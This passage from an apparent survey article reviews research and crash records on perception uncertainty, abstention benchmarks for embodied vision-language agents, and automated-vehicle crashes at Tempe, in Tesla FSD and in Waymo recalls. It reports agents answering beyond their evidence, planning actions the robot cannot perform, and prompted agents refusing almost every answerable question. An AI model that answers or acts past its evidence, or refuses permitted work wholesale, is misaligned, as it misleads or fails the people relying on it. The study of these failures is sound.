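Some researchers train a model's confidence directly. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) disturbs the relevant part of an image by different amounts and teaches the model to state lower confidence when the disturbance is greater. This made the model's stated confidence better match how often it was correct. Of these methods, it comes closest to training confidence to reflect visibility. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give separate confidences for what it sees and for its reasoning.

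*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on what the second method achieves. It varied parts of the text in which a model describes and reasons about an image, then checked whether the visual confidence changed. The confidence stayed nearly the same in about 64–73% of cases before the calibration training and 70–79% after it. The test concerns the model's written description, so the confidence could still depend directly on the image. But robot designers shouldn't assume that "visual confidence" reflects what the model has just described.

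A second sensor can supply evidence that the camera has lost. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, combined a camera and a laser scanner to find pedestrians. They converted each detector's confidence $a$ into a likelihood ratio, which compares how often that confidence occurs with and without a pedestrian, and multiplied the two:

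$$\frac{p(a_1 \mid \text{pedestrian})}{p(a_1 \mid \text{none})} \times \frac{p(a_2 \mid \text{pedestrian})}{p(a_2 \mid \text{none})}$$

Ratios of 4 and 3 would multiply the odds of a pedestrian by 12, for example from even odds to 12 to 1. In fog, the same confidences are weaker evidence, so a small network corrects both ratios using the part of the camera image around each detection. Ideally, it moves them towards 1 where the conditions make a sensor unreliable. Unlike in the three experiments, training here ties the score to local viewing conditions.

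They measured average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, on a driving dataset with simulated fog.

| | Clear | Fog, 30 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Laser scanner alone | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Both, without correction | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Both, with correction | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The correction helps more in fog, as expected. But the network was trained and tested on the same fog levels, and the experiment measured detection without letting the network abstain. Fog also weakened the laser scanner more than the camera, so the choice of second sensor matters. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to a camera and laser scanner helped at every fog density. However, they did not apply the simulated fog to the radar signal, reasoning that its 4 mm wavelength is far larger than the droplets, so the experiment could not test whether real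 fog affects radar.

The corrected score exists only for detections that at least one sensor has produced. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, the robot receives the same output as it would for an empty road.

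## Embodied agents that answer or act when they should abstain

A robot's planner has to work with whatever the perception software outputs, even if the software has missed a pedestrian standing in the road. In many research robots, the planner is now a vision-language model that answers a user's request or turns it into a plan. The model can abstain by replying that it can't tell or by asking which object the user means.

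An agent may need to abstain because of ambiguous language, missing evidence or uncertain geometry. If a user asks about "the white cabinet" in a room that has two, the robot can ask which one they mean. If someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet before the robot has been in the bathroom, it can go and check. The robot may also misjudge which of two chairs is larger, even with both in full view. Another viewpoint or a measurement would help, but the robot will seek one only if it detects that its first estimate is uncertain.

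### Five reasons to decline a question

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark for embodied question answering, in which an agent answers questions about a 3D scene either from a recorded walk through it or by exploring it. First, 50 people wrote 500 questions about such recordings, and 32.4% of the questions called for abstention. Annotators then wrote 1,636 questions that call for abstention, covering five reasons to abstain. The benchmark pairs them with 1,636 answerable questions from an older benchmark, OpenEQA.

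The table gives the abstention recall of two models and of people for each reason.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | What is on the white cabinet? (there are several) | 4% | 4% | 89% |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15% | 13% | 75% |
| False assumption | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (there is none) | 40% | 13% | 94% |
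| Needs physical action | What is inside the box? | 61% | 25% | 99% |
| Information not available | Who put the vase on the table? | 86% | 52% | 99% |
| All questions | | 42.79% | 22.19% | 91.17% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had the highest recall of the six models compared. GPT-4o (2024) reached 32%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) 29%, Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) 1%.

The overall figure of 42.79% is a poor measure of how well Gemini recognises the limits of its perception. Its recall averages about 74% on the two types of question where the robot lacks evidence, either because the information is missing or because it would have to open or move something. Recall averages about 10% on unclear references and matters of taste, which a better camera or depth estimate would not resolve. Most of the gap to human performance therefore comes from language.

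GPT-4o judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it recognised 85% of the abstentions that human labellers had identified. If it missed the same share of Gemini's abstentions, Gemini's true recall would be about 50%, still far below the human figure.

In a second set of results, Gemini's abstention recall was 44.1% and its precision 91.7%, which implies that it declined only about 4% of the answerable questions. However, half of the benchmark's questions warrant abstention, a higher share than in the survey. If the share were 32.4% and the model behaved the same way, precision would be about 84%. Out of 1,000 questions with that mix, the model would answer about 181 that it should have declined.

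Unclear questions also made an exploring agent reach the right place less often (61% of runs, down from 77%) and process more images (51 on average, up from 36). Wu and colleagues compared path lengths in 100 successful runs. Based on their percentages, 20 of 27 paths became longer when the question asked for unavailable information or needed physical action, so the agent often kept searching for evidence that exploring could not provide. When the reference was unclear or the question was a matter of taste, 28 of 55 paths became shorter.

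### Larger models, more reasoning and cautious prompts

Larger models were somewhat better at abstaining, mainly because they made fewer unwarranted abstentions. In the Qwen3-VL family (2025), precision rose steadily from 67% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 32 billion. Recall rose from 24% at 2 billion parameters to 34% at 8 billion, then fell to 31% at 32 billion.

Reasoning before answering lowered recall in the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning abstained on 22% of the questions that warranted it, compared with 31% for the ordinary version. Its precision was slightly higher, at 92%, and its answers scored the same for correctness. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to find an interpretation that lets it answer, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

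Prompts had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues tried two on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on HM-EQA, an agent that explores the scene. The short prompt told the model that the question might require abstention, and the detailed one listed the five reasons for abstaining, with rules for recognising each. The last column is calculated from their recall and precision.

| | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Answerable questions declined |
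|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no added prompt | 29% | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short prompt | 76% | 57% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed prompt | 62% | 60% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, no added prompt | 27% | 57% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, short prompt | 82% | 56% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, detailed prompt | 99% | 50% | 100% |

With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA declined 367 of 368 questions, and the one it answered was one it should have declined. Yet its F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, rose from 37% to 66%. F1 is a bad way to choose between agents here because half the benchmark's questions warrant abstention, so an agent that declines everything gets 67%, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60%.

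Fine-tuning on examples from the benchmark raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall from 27% to 83% and its precision from 78% to 89%, but the fine-tuned models had learned that certain words, such as "who" and "design", tend to appear in questions that call for abstention. A version fine-tuned on the text alone reached 86% recall and 87% precision, and a simple classifier that counts words did about as well.

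This is partly a weakness of the benchmark. Its answerable questions come from OpenEQA, while new annotators wrote the others, so differences in wording can reveal which group a question belongs to. In a real home, the same question can belong to either group. "What shape is the mirror?" has an answer in a room with one mirror but needs clarification in a room with two, and the fine-tuned model gave the same reply in both. Wu and colleagues propose collecting identical questions across different scenes, which would remove this shortcut.

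### Hidden objects and misleading viewpoints

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) removes most of the language problem by asking clear questions about simulated rooms and changing only what the camera can see. Its benchmark, SpatialUncertain, has two parts. In the first, a piece of furniture hides some or all of a target object, and the model is asked for the target's location, distance or size. If less than 5% of the target is visible, the right answer to these questions is "Cannot determine".

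The second part uses perspective. An object of size $L$ at distance $Z$ covers about $fL/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A chair 1 m wide and 2 m away therefore looks 1.67 times as wide as a chair 1.2 m wide and 4 m away. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera towards one of two similar objects until the image suggested the wrong size relation, as in this example. They then asked the model which object was physically larger and recorded whether it gave the true relation, gave the apparent one or abstained.

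The first three columns of figures refer to hidden objects, and the last to the misleading views.

| Model (year of release) | Correct when answerable | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Followed misleading appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 44% | 64% | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 52% | 42% | 45% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 52% | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 63% | 8% | 54% | 66% |
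| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 57% | 49% | 51% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 66% | 8% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (2025) | 63% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59% | 21% | 53% | 61% |

Newer models did not consistently abstain better. GPT-5.4's recall was a third of GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o's was high partly because it declined about a quarter of the answerable questions. The models did well when asked directly whether the target was visible, so many of them could detect that it was hidden and still give a definite answer about its position or size. In a smaller test with no image, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 49% of the questions about hidden objects. This resembles the behavior of the vision-language models that stayed confident in fog and on blank images.

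GPT-4o abstained on 38% of the misleading views and on about 38% of the views in which appearance and true size agreed, so its abstentions on the misleading views were no better than random. Zhang and colleagues point out that abstaining on a misleading view is a cautious response and not the only right one. The floor or the wall may contain enough perspective cues to work out the true sizes.

Some models could choose a better view more easily than they could recognise that they needed one. When asked to pick the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 was right 71% of the time. In a second task, it could either answer from the misleading view or abstain first and then choose another. It succeeded on 28.5% of these questions. (The exact scores on this second task are doubtful. A correct first answer is supposed to count as a success, but two of the open models have lower scores than their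 reported share of correct first answers.)

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with less success than the similar probe that detected VGGT's bad poses. The probes could easily recover which object looked larger, but were close to chance at recovering which was actually larger. The test used only 270 views and averaged the activations over each object, so a more elaborate probe might recover more. So far, there is no evidence that the model encodes which object is actually larger when its answers are wrong.

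### What improved the answers about geometry

Zhang and colleagues tested a structured prompt that made the model check whether it had enough evidence and whether the viewpoint was misleading before it answered. For GPT-5-mini, abstention recall on hidden objects rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, the model made about 5 more correct abstentions and gave 9 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The prompt is worth using only if answering an unanswerable question does nearly twice as much harm as losing a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.3 points of recall and lost 6.4 points of accuracy.

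Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised abstention recall for hidden objects from 69% to 95% on held-out scenes, and accuracy on answerable questions from 53% to 75%. On misleading views, the fine-tuned model never answered from the misleading appearance, but it abstained in 86% of cases and gave the true relation in only 14%.

This result is encouraging because the model still answered 79% of the size questions correctly on ordinary views, so it had not learned to decline them all. However, the percentages for misleading views are consistent with a test set of as few as 29 examples. The camera was also off to one side in the misleading views but about equally far from both objects in the ordinary ones, so the model may have learned to abstain whenever the camera is off-centre. That would be a visual version of the wording shortcut in AbstainEQA.

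A second viewpoint helped more than depth information. On 209 misleading views, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the true relation 25% of the time from the image alone, 33% with an estimated depth map, and 51% with a second image from a better position. The depth map also raised the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance, from 57% to 65%.

The depth map was a weak test because its colours showed which parts were closer but not their distances in metres. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the true distances to both objects as text. An object's size is proportional to its length in pixels times its distance, so the model then needed only to compare the two lengths in the image, but it mostly became unsure. An accurate depth estimate is of limited use to a planner that can't combine it with the image.

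The misleading effect also occurred with photographs of real rooms. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini which object was larger in 35 pairs, each shown from two viewpoints, and it gave conflicting answers for 30 of them. They could detect these errors without measuring the objects, because a change of viewpoint can't change which one is larger.

### When a reconstruction makes the agent worse

An agent can also receive its geometry from a separate model. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings, such as finding out whether three cups form an equilateral triangle. In one version, VGGT reconstructs the scene, software turns the reconstruction into a scene graph (a list of objects and their spatial relations), and Gemini 3.1 (2026) uses the graph to answer. In another, the graph comes from the simulator's exact 3D data.

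On the tasks about geometric configuration, which include the triangle, the accuracies were:

| | One fixed view | Free exploration, up to 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 with images only | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 with VGGT's reconstruction | 9.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 with true 3D data | 70.8% | 88.0% |
| People | 32.4% | 74.3% |

Gemini could evidently use correct geometry, so the poor result with VGGT comes from errors in the reconstruction or in the conversion to a graph. A modest depth error can distort the triangle enough to explain it. If three cups stand 30 cm apart and one appears 3 cm too far from the midpoint between the other two, two sides grow to 32.6 cm and the graph no longer describes an equilateral triangle. VGGT's lack of a metric scale can't explain the result, because a triangle's shape doesn't depend on its size.

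In the failures that Hong and colleagues inspected, the most common error was duplication, in which one partly seen object became several. They also found invented objects and distorted relations such as contact and containment. They give counting objects behind obstacles as another example of harm, because accuracy fell from 3.3% to 0%, but there were probably only 30 such tasks, so the drop would be a single answer.

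Hong and colleagues don't mention passing VGGT's confidence values to the agent along with the reconstruction. They observe that the language model tends to treat the graph as reliable, and they recommend building graphs that separate reliable 3D evidence from ambiguous evidence. VGGT's point confidence was available at the start of the pipeline, but apparently neither the graph nor any decision rule used it, which is an example of the confidence-accountability gap between two pieces of software.

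Passing the confidence along would not have been enough, because it is badly scaled and Gemini would also need a rule for handling a doubtful graph. An obvious fallback would be to ignore the graph and use the images. With free exploration, the VGGT graph lowered Gemini's average accuracy over the ten categories from 56.9% to 51.6%. It lowered accuracy from 52% to 32% on objects seen through transparent material, but raised it from 68% to 76% on objects that look different from different angles. A rule that could tell when the graph helps would do better than always using it or never using it.

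The agents in ESI-Bench also had to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each final answer. Hong and colleagues report that models often committed early with high confidence, regardless of the quality of the evidence. In one example, an agent deciding whether an object was a cupboard or a piano guessed cupboard, moved to views that could only confirm the guess, and then gave the wrong answer with more confidence. People looked for views that could distinguish between competing explanations in 63% of runs, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.1 and 29% for GPT-5 (2025). People also changed their answer more than twice as often.

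The agents' stated confidence had no effect in the benchmark, which scored only their answers and set no threshold for sending an agent back for another look. The prompt told agents not to answer until they had enough evidence, but left them to judge when that was. (Monitors that watch a whole navigation run take that judgment away from the planner.) Allowing more steps didn't help much, as Gemini's accuracy levelled off after 15 to 20 steps and fell slightly beyond 40.

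### Instructions that a robot should not carry out

The same tendency appears when models plan actions. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models 6,069 instructions about images from robot datasets. Every instruction warranted abstention, for example because the object was missing, the robot lacked the necessary sense or the request was contradictory. Abstention rates ranged from 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B (2026) to 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview (2026), which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%.

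Language problems were again the hardest. On average, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was missing and 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. In the GPT-5.4 family (2026), model size made little difference, but more reasoning lowered the abstention rate. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helps a model devise workarounds. For instance, when a task required judging an object by touch, GPT-5.4 sometimes planned to squeeze the object even though the robot had no touch sensor.

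Adding an abstention policy and examples to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. These gains are hard to interpret because the benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out. It measures abstention recall but not precision, so a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. The AbstainEQA results show that a prompt can produce this behaviour.

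These figures cover models released by spring 2026. None of the four benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated arm in the mirror tests, and those tests measured task success, not abstention. The trends across model generations are too inconsistent to predict how a later model would perform.

### The case for fewer abstentions

A robot that keeps stopping or asking questions is of little use. Some replies that these benchmarks count as failures would be helpful. If a room has two white cabinets and a user asks what is on the white cabinet, a robot could reply that the one by the window holds a lamp and the one by the door is empty. Under AbstainEQA's judging instructions, any concrete answer counts as a failure to abstain, even one that lists several possibilities. Some of the replies counted as misses in the models' 4% recall on unclear references may therefore be sensible,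 though Wu and colleagues also show examples in which the model just picked one object.

The Yes-Man benchmark raises a similar problem. If someone asks for a wooden block to be moved and there are several, moving any of them may be fine, and a wrong choice is easy to correct. Yeke and colleagues also classify 287 of GPT-5.4's plans as failures because they included a search for an object that wasn't in view. Searching is a reasonable fallback for a robot that can move its camera, but the error in these plans was relying on the search to succeed.

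The cost rule gives a way to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Take 1,000 questions with the survey's share of 324 that warrant abstention, and suppose that Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaves as it did on AbstainEQA. Without an added prompt, it declines 93 of the 324 and 58 of the 676 answerable questions. With the short prompt, it declines 246 and 389. The prompt adds 153 warranted abstentions and 331 unwarranted ones, so it pays off only if an answer that should have been withheld costs at least 2.2 times as much as a needless refusal. (This ignores answerable questions that the model would have got wrong.)

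The harm from a wrong answer about the colour of a sofa is probably lower than that. If an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, a false "dry" could lead to a fall, while a needless refusal would only annoy them briefly. A single prompt or threshold for all questions will make the agent too cautious about the sofa or too bold about the floor, and none of the four benchmarks weights wrong answers and needless refusals differently.

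## Road vehicle crashes in which perception problems triggered no timely response

An automated vehicle that wrongly perceives a clear road can kill someone, and one that brakes hard for no reason can also cause a crash. US accident investigators and regulators have published records of several cases in which an automated vehicle kept driving despite perception problems. This can happen because the software produces no warning signal, because no decision rule uses the signal, or because a rule responds to it too weakly or too late. The fix depends on which fault occurred, because the vehicle can't respond without both a warning signal and a rule that uses it.

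### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the vehicle's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline of what the software computed.

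ATG's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and the typical goal of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of unknown class, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history and started a new one.

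| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown (lidar) | stationary, not in the car's path | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary, not in the car's path | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane | none |
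| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary, not in the car's path | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path | plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path | alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

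The small loss of speed after 2.5 seconds was for a right turn planned at the next junction, not for the pedestrian.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian from about 107 m away, and the software tracked an object at her position until the impact. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from an unbroken tracking history, which it erased each time it changed her classification.

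### Changes of class that no rule used

The changes of class were a warning signal. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had labelled the same person a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. The signal first appeared at 5.2 seconds, when the lidar's label contradicted the radar's, and was clear between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. The NTSB describes no rule that slowed the car or alerted the operator when an object's class was unstable. Instead, the class changes made things worse by causing the software to delete the evidence that she was moving across the road.

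A suitable rule could have been as simple as braking when an object near the car's lane repeatedly changes class. ATG limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Based on the recorded speeds, the car needed roughly 42 m to stop under those limits. It had nearly 50 m left at 2.6 seconds before impact, so a rule that triggered braking then could have stopped it in time. The last chance for a full stop came at about 2.2 seconds before impact. When the software recognised an emergency, at 1.2 seconds, about 22 m remained.

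It is less certain that such a rule would have been usable in everyday driving. The NTSB report gives no figure for how often the software reclassified parked cars, bushes or signs. If it did so every few hundred metres, a car that braked each time would have been undriveable.

After the crash, ATG instead changed its prediction software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested several software changes together, so it can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

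### Braking held back for one second

An emergency rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was too lenient. ATG defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

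The one-second delay was only part of the problem. If the car had braked as hard as ATG's limits allowed from 1.2 seconds onwards, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking would have built up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Local police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m, just short of her. (These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly, so the real speeds would have been somewhat higher.)

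The operator was the fallback, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also faulted ATG, which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator. A person with little to do for most of a shift is a weak fallback, particularly when the first alert sounds 0.2 seconds before impact.

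The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but ATG switched it off whenever its own software drove, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, which avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

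### Why designers suppress responses

ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for hazards that didn't exist. The concern is reasonable because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every million kilometres and its software reports a false one every thousand. Without a delay, the car brakes hard unnecessarily a thousand times for every real emergency. If 99% of the false alarms disappear within a second, waiting that long reduces the number to ten. However, a car moving at the speed of the Tempe car travels 19 m in that second.

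Needless hard braking is dangerous mainly because vehicles behind may not stop in time. ATG had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB report doesn't specify how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking, so it is unclear whether false alarms caused any of them.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response can be reasonable in a developmental system. It objected that ATG combined the delay with a policy of not braking once a crash had become unavoidable, without enough other safeguards. A response that would do little harm in a false alarm is justified at a lower probability of failure than one that would do more. ATG's software could have sounded an alert or begun to brake gently while it verified the hazard, since neither would have done much harm if the alarm was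 false.

After the crash, ATG removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

Some false alarms do less harm than feared. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in Tesla cars that it had opened in 2022. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Designers who suppress responses need such evidence to judge how much suppression is worthwhile, though it doesn't show that unexpected braking is harmless in general.

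### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

On the day NHTSA closed the braking case, it sent Tesla a long list of questions about the opposite problem, cars that warned their drivers late or not at all. The questions concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software that tries to detect when the cameras are impaired. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

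NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It lists six more incidents for review and defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

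In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. A car that doesn't detect the impairment has no warning signal to act on. A late alert could mean that the signal came late or that a rule waited too long to act on it. NHTSA hasn't publicly classified the nine crashes by these faults, so the share due to each is unknown.

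NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD used the same impaired images to drive and to detect the impairment, so one cause could disable both. The vision-language models that stayed confident in simulated fog show that software can fail to register poor visibility, but no public evidence shows whether Tesla's confidence values behaved the same way.

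Information about Tesla's reply comes mainly from NHTSA's summaries. Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the detection system or in which cars. Tesla gave no immediate comment to Sriram and Shepardson, who covered the upgrade of the investigation for Reuters.

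In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asks how FSD identifies an obscured view, giving "confidence scores, sensor status monitoring" as examples. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it takes from recognition to the alert and to disengagement. The answers would help to separate the faults, since a long first interval would point to a weak signal and a long wait between recognition and alert would point to a lenient rule.

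For each crash, NHTSA wants a count of alerts about degraded visibility, divided into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". If a crash had only non-driver-facing alerts, the car would have detected the problem without warning the driver. The agency also demands the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

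An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA decides how to resolve a case, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla's answers to the agency's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the requests for the crash data and the radar document, in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The request that mentions confidence scores kept its August deadline. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case, which remains unresolved.

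### Waymo's pole and flood recalls

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map in all 672 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation, and had already updated them when it filed the recall report.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision.

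1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The second condition implies that the software had detected the pole, since it can't score an object that it has missed. Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the score corresponds to the cost of failure in the cost rule, not to the probability. Calibrating the detector's confidence would then not have helped, because a car can detect an object with full confidence and still drive into it if the software rates the collision as nearly harmless.

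The pole crash therefore looks like a failure of the decision rule, although the filing doesn't confirm this and lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Waymo attributes the low score to its perception system, which might have mistaken the pole for something soft, such as a plant. In that case, the planner would have applied a sensible rule to a wrong input.

Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added a hard road edge to the map where one was missing. The new edge keeps the car away from the pole even if the damage score is wrong again, but only where the map is correct.

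A later recall is a clearer example of a lenient rule. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable "and proceeded at reduced speed". The car had a warning signal and a rule for responding to it, but it slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo doesn't explain why the rule allowed this. Stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, which may be why the defect concerned only higher-speed roads.

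The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive when there is a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The abstention therefore happens earlier, before a car must either stop in traffic or enter the water.

A third defect involves freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the company's cars might drive into these zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first fault calls for a different rule and the second for better perception.

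### Confidence values that remain unpublished

None of these records contains the confidence values behind the vehicle's decisions. The NTSB's timeline gives the class that ATG's software chose at each moment, but not the probability it assigned to that class. An ordinary threshold might have caught the problem if the bicycle label at 2.6 seconds had a confidence of 0.40, but if the confidence was 0.95, only the label's changes over time would have revealed it. Waymo's filing on the pole crash gives neither the value of the damage score nor a threshold.

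In August 2025, Tesla answered a set of follow-up questions from NHTSA and requested confidential treatment for the whole response. No public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla could make the same request for its answer about confidence scores. The company also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

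Crash files contain almost only failures, so publishing the scores from the crashes would still not be enough to calculate a failure-prediction AUROC or check calibration. Both also require scores from the many cases that ended safely.

The same limit applies to the alerts that NHTSA requested for each crash. They could show the share of crashes in which FSD warned the driver in time, which is a form of abstention recall. Measuring abstention precision would also require alerts from drives without crashes and a judgment about whether the cameras had really been impaired.

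## Navigation systems that tie perception uncertainty to a decision

The crash records leave out the cars' confidence values and most of the thresholds applied to them. Papers on experimental navigation systems usually give both, so they show more clearly what a robot needs in order to act on uncertainty. Its planner needs the uncertainty in a usable form, such as a margin in centimetres, and a rule for responding to it by changing path, stopping or taking another observation. Several systems get such a margin from conformal prediction.

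### Choosing a margin from past errors

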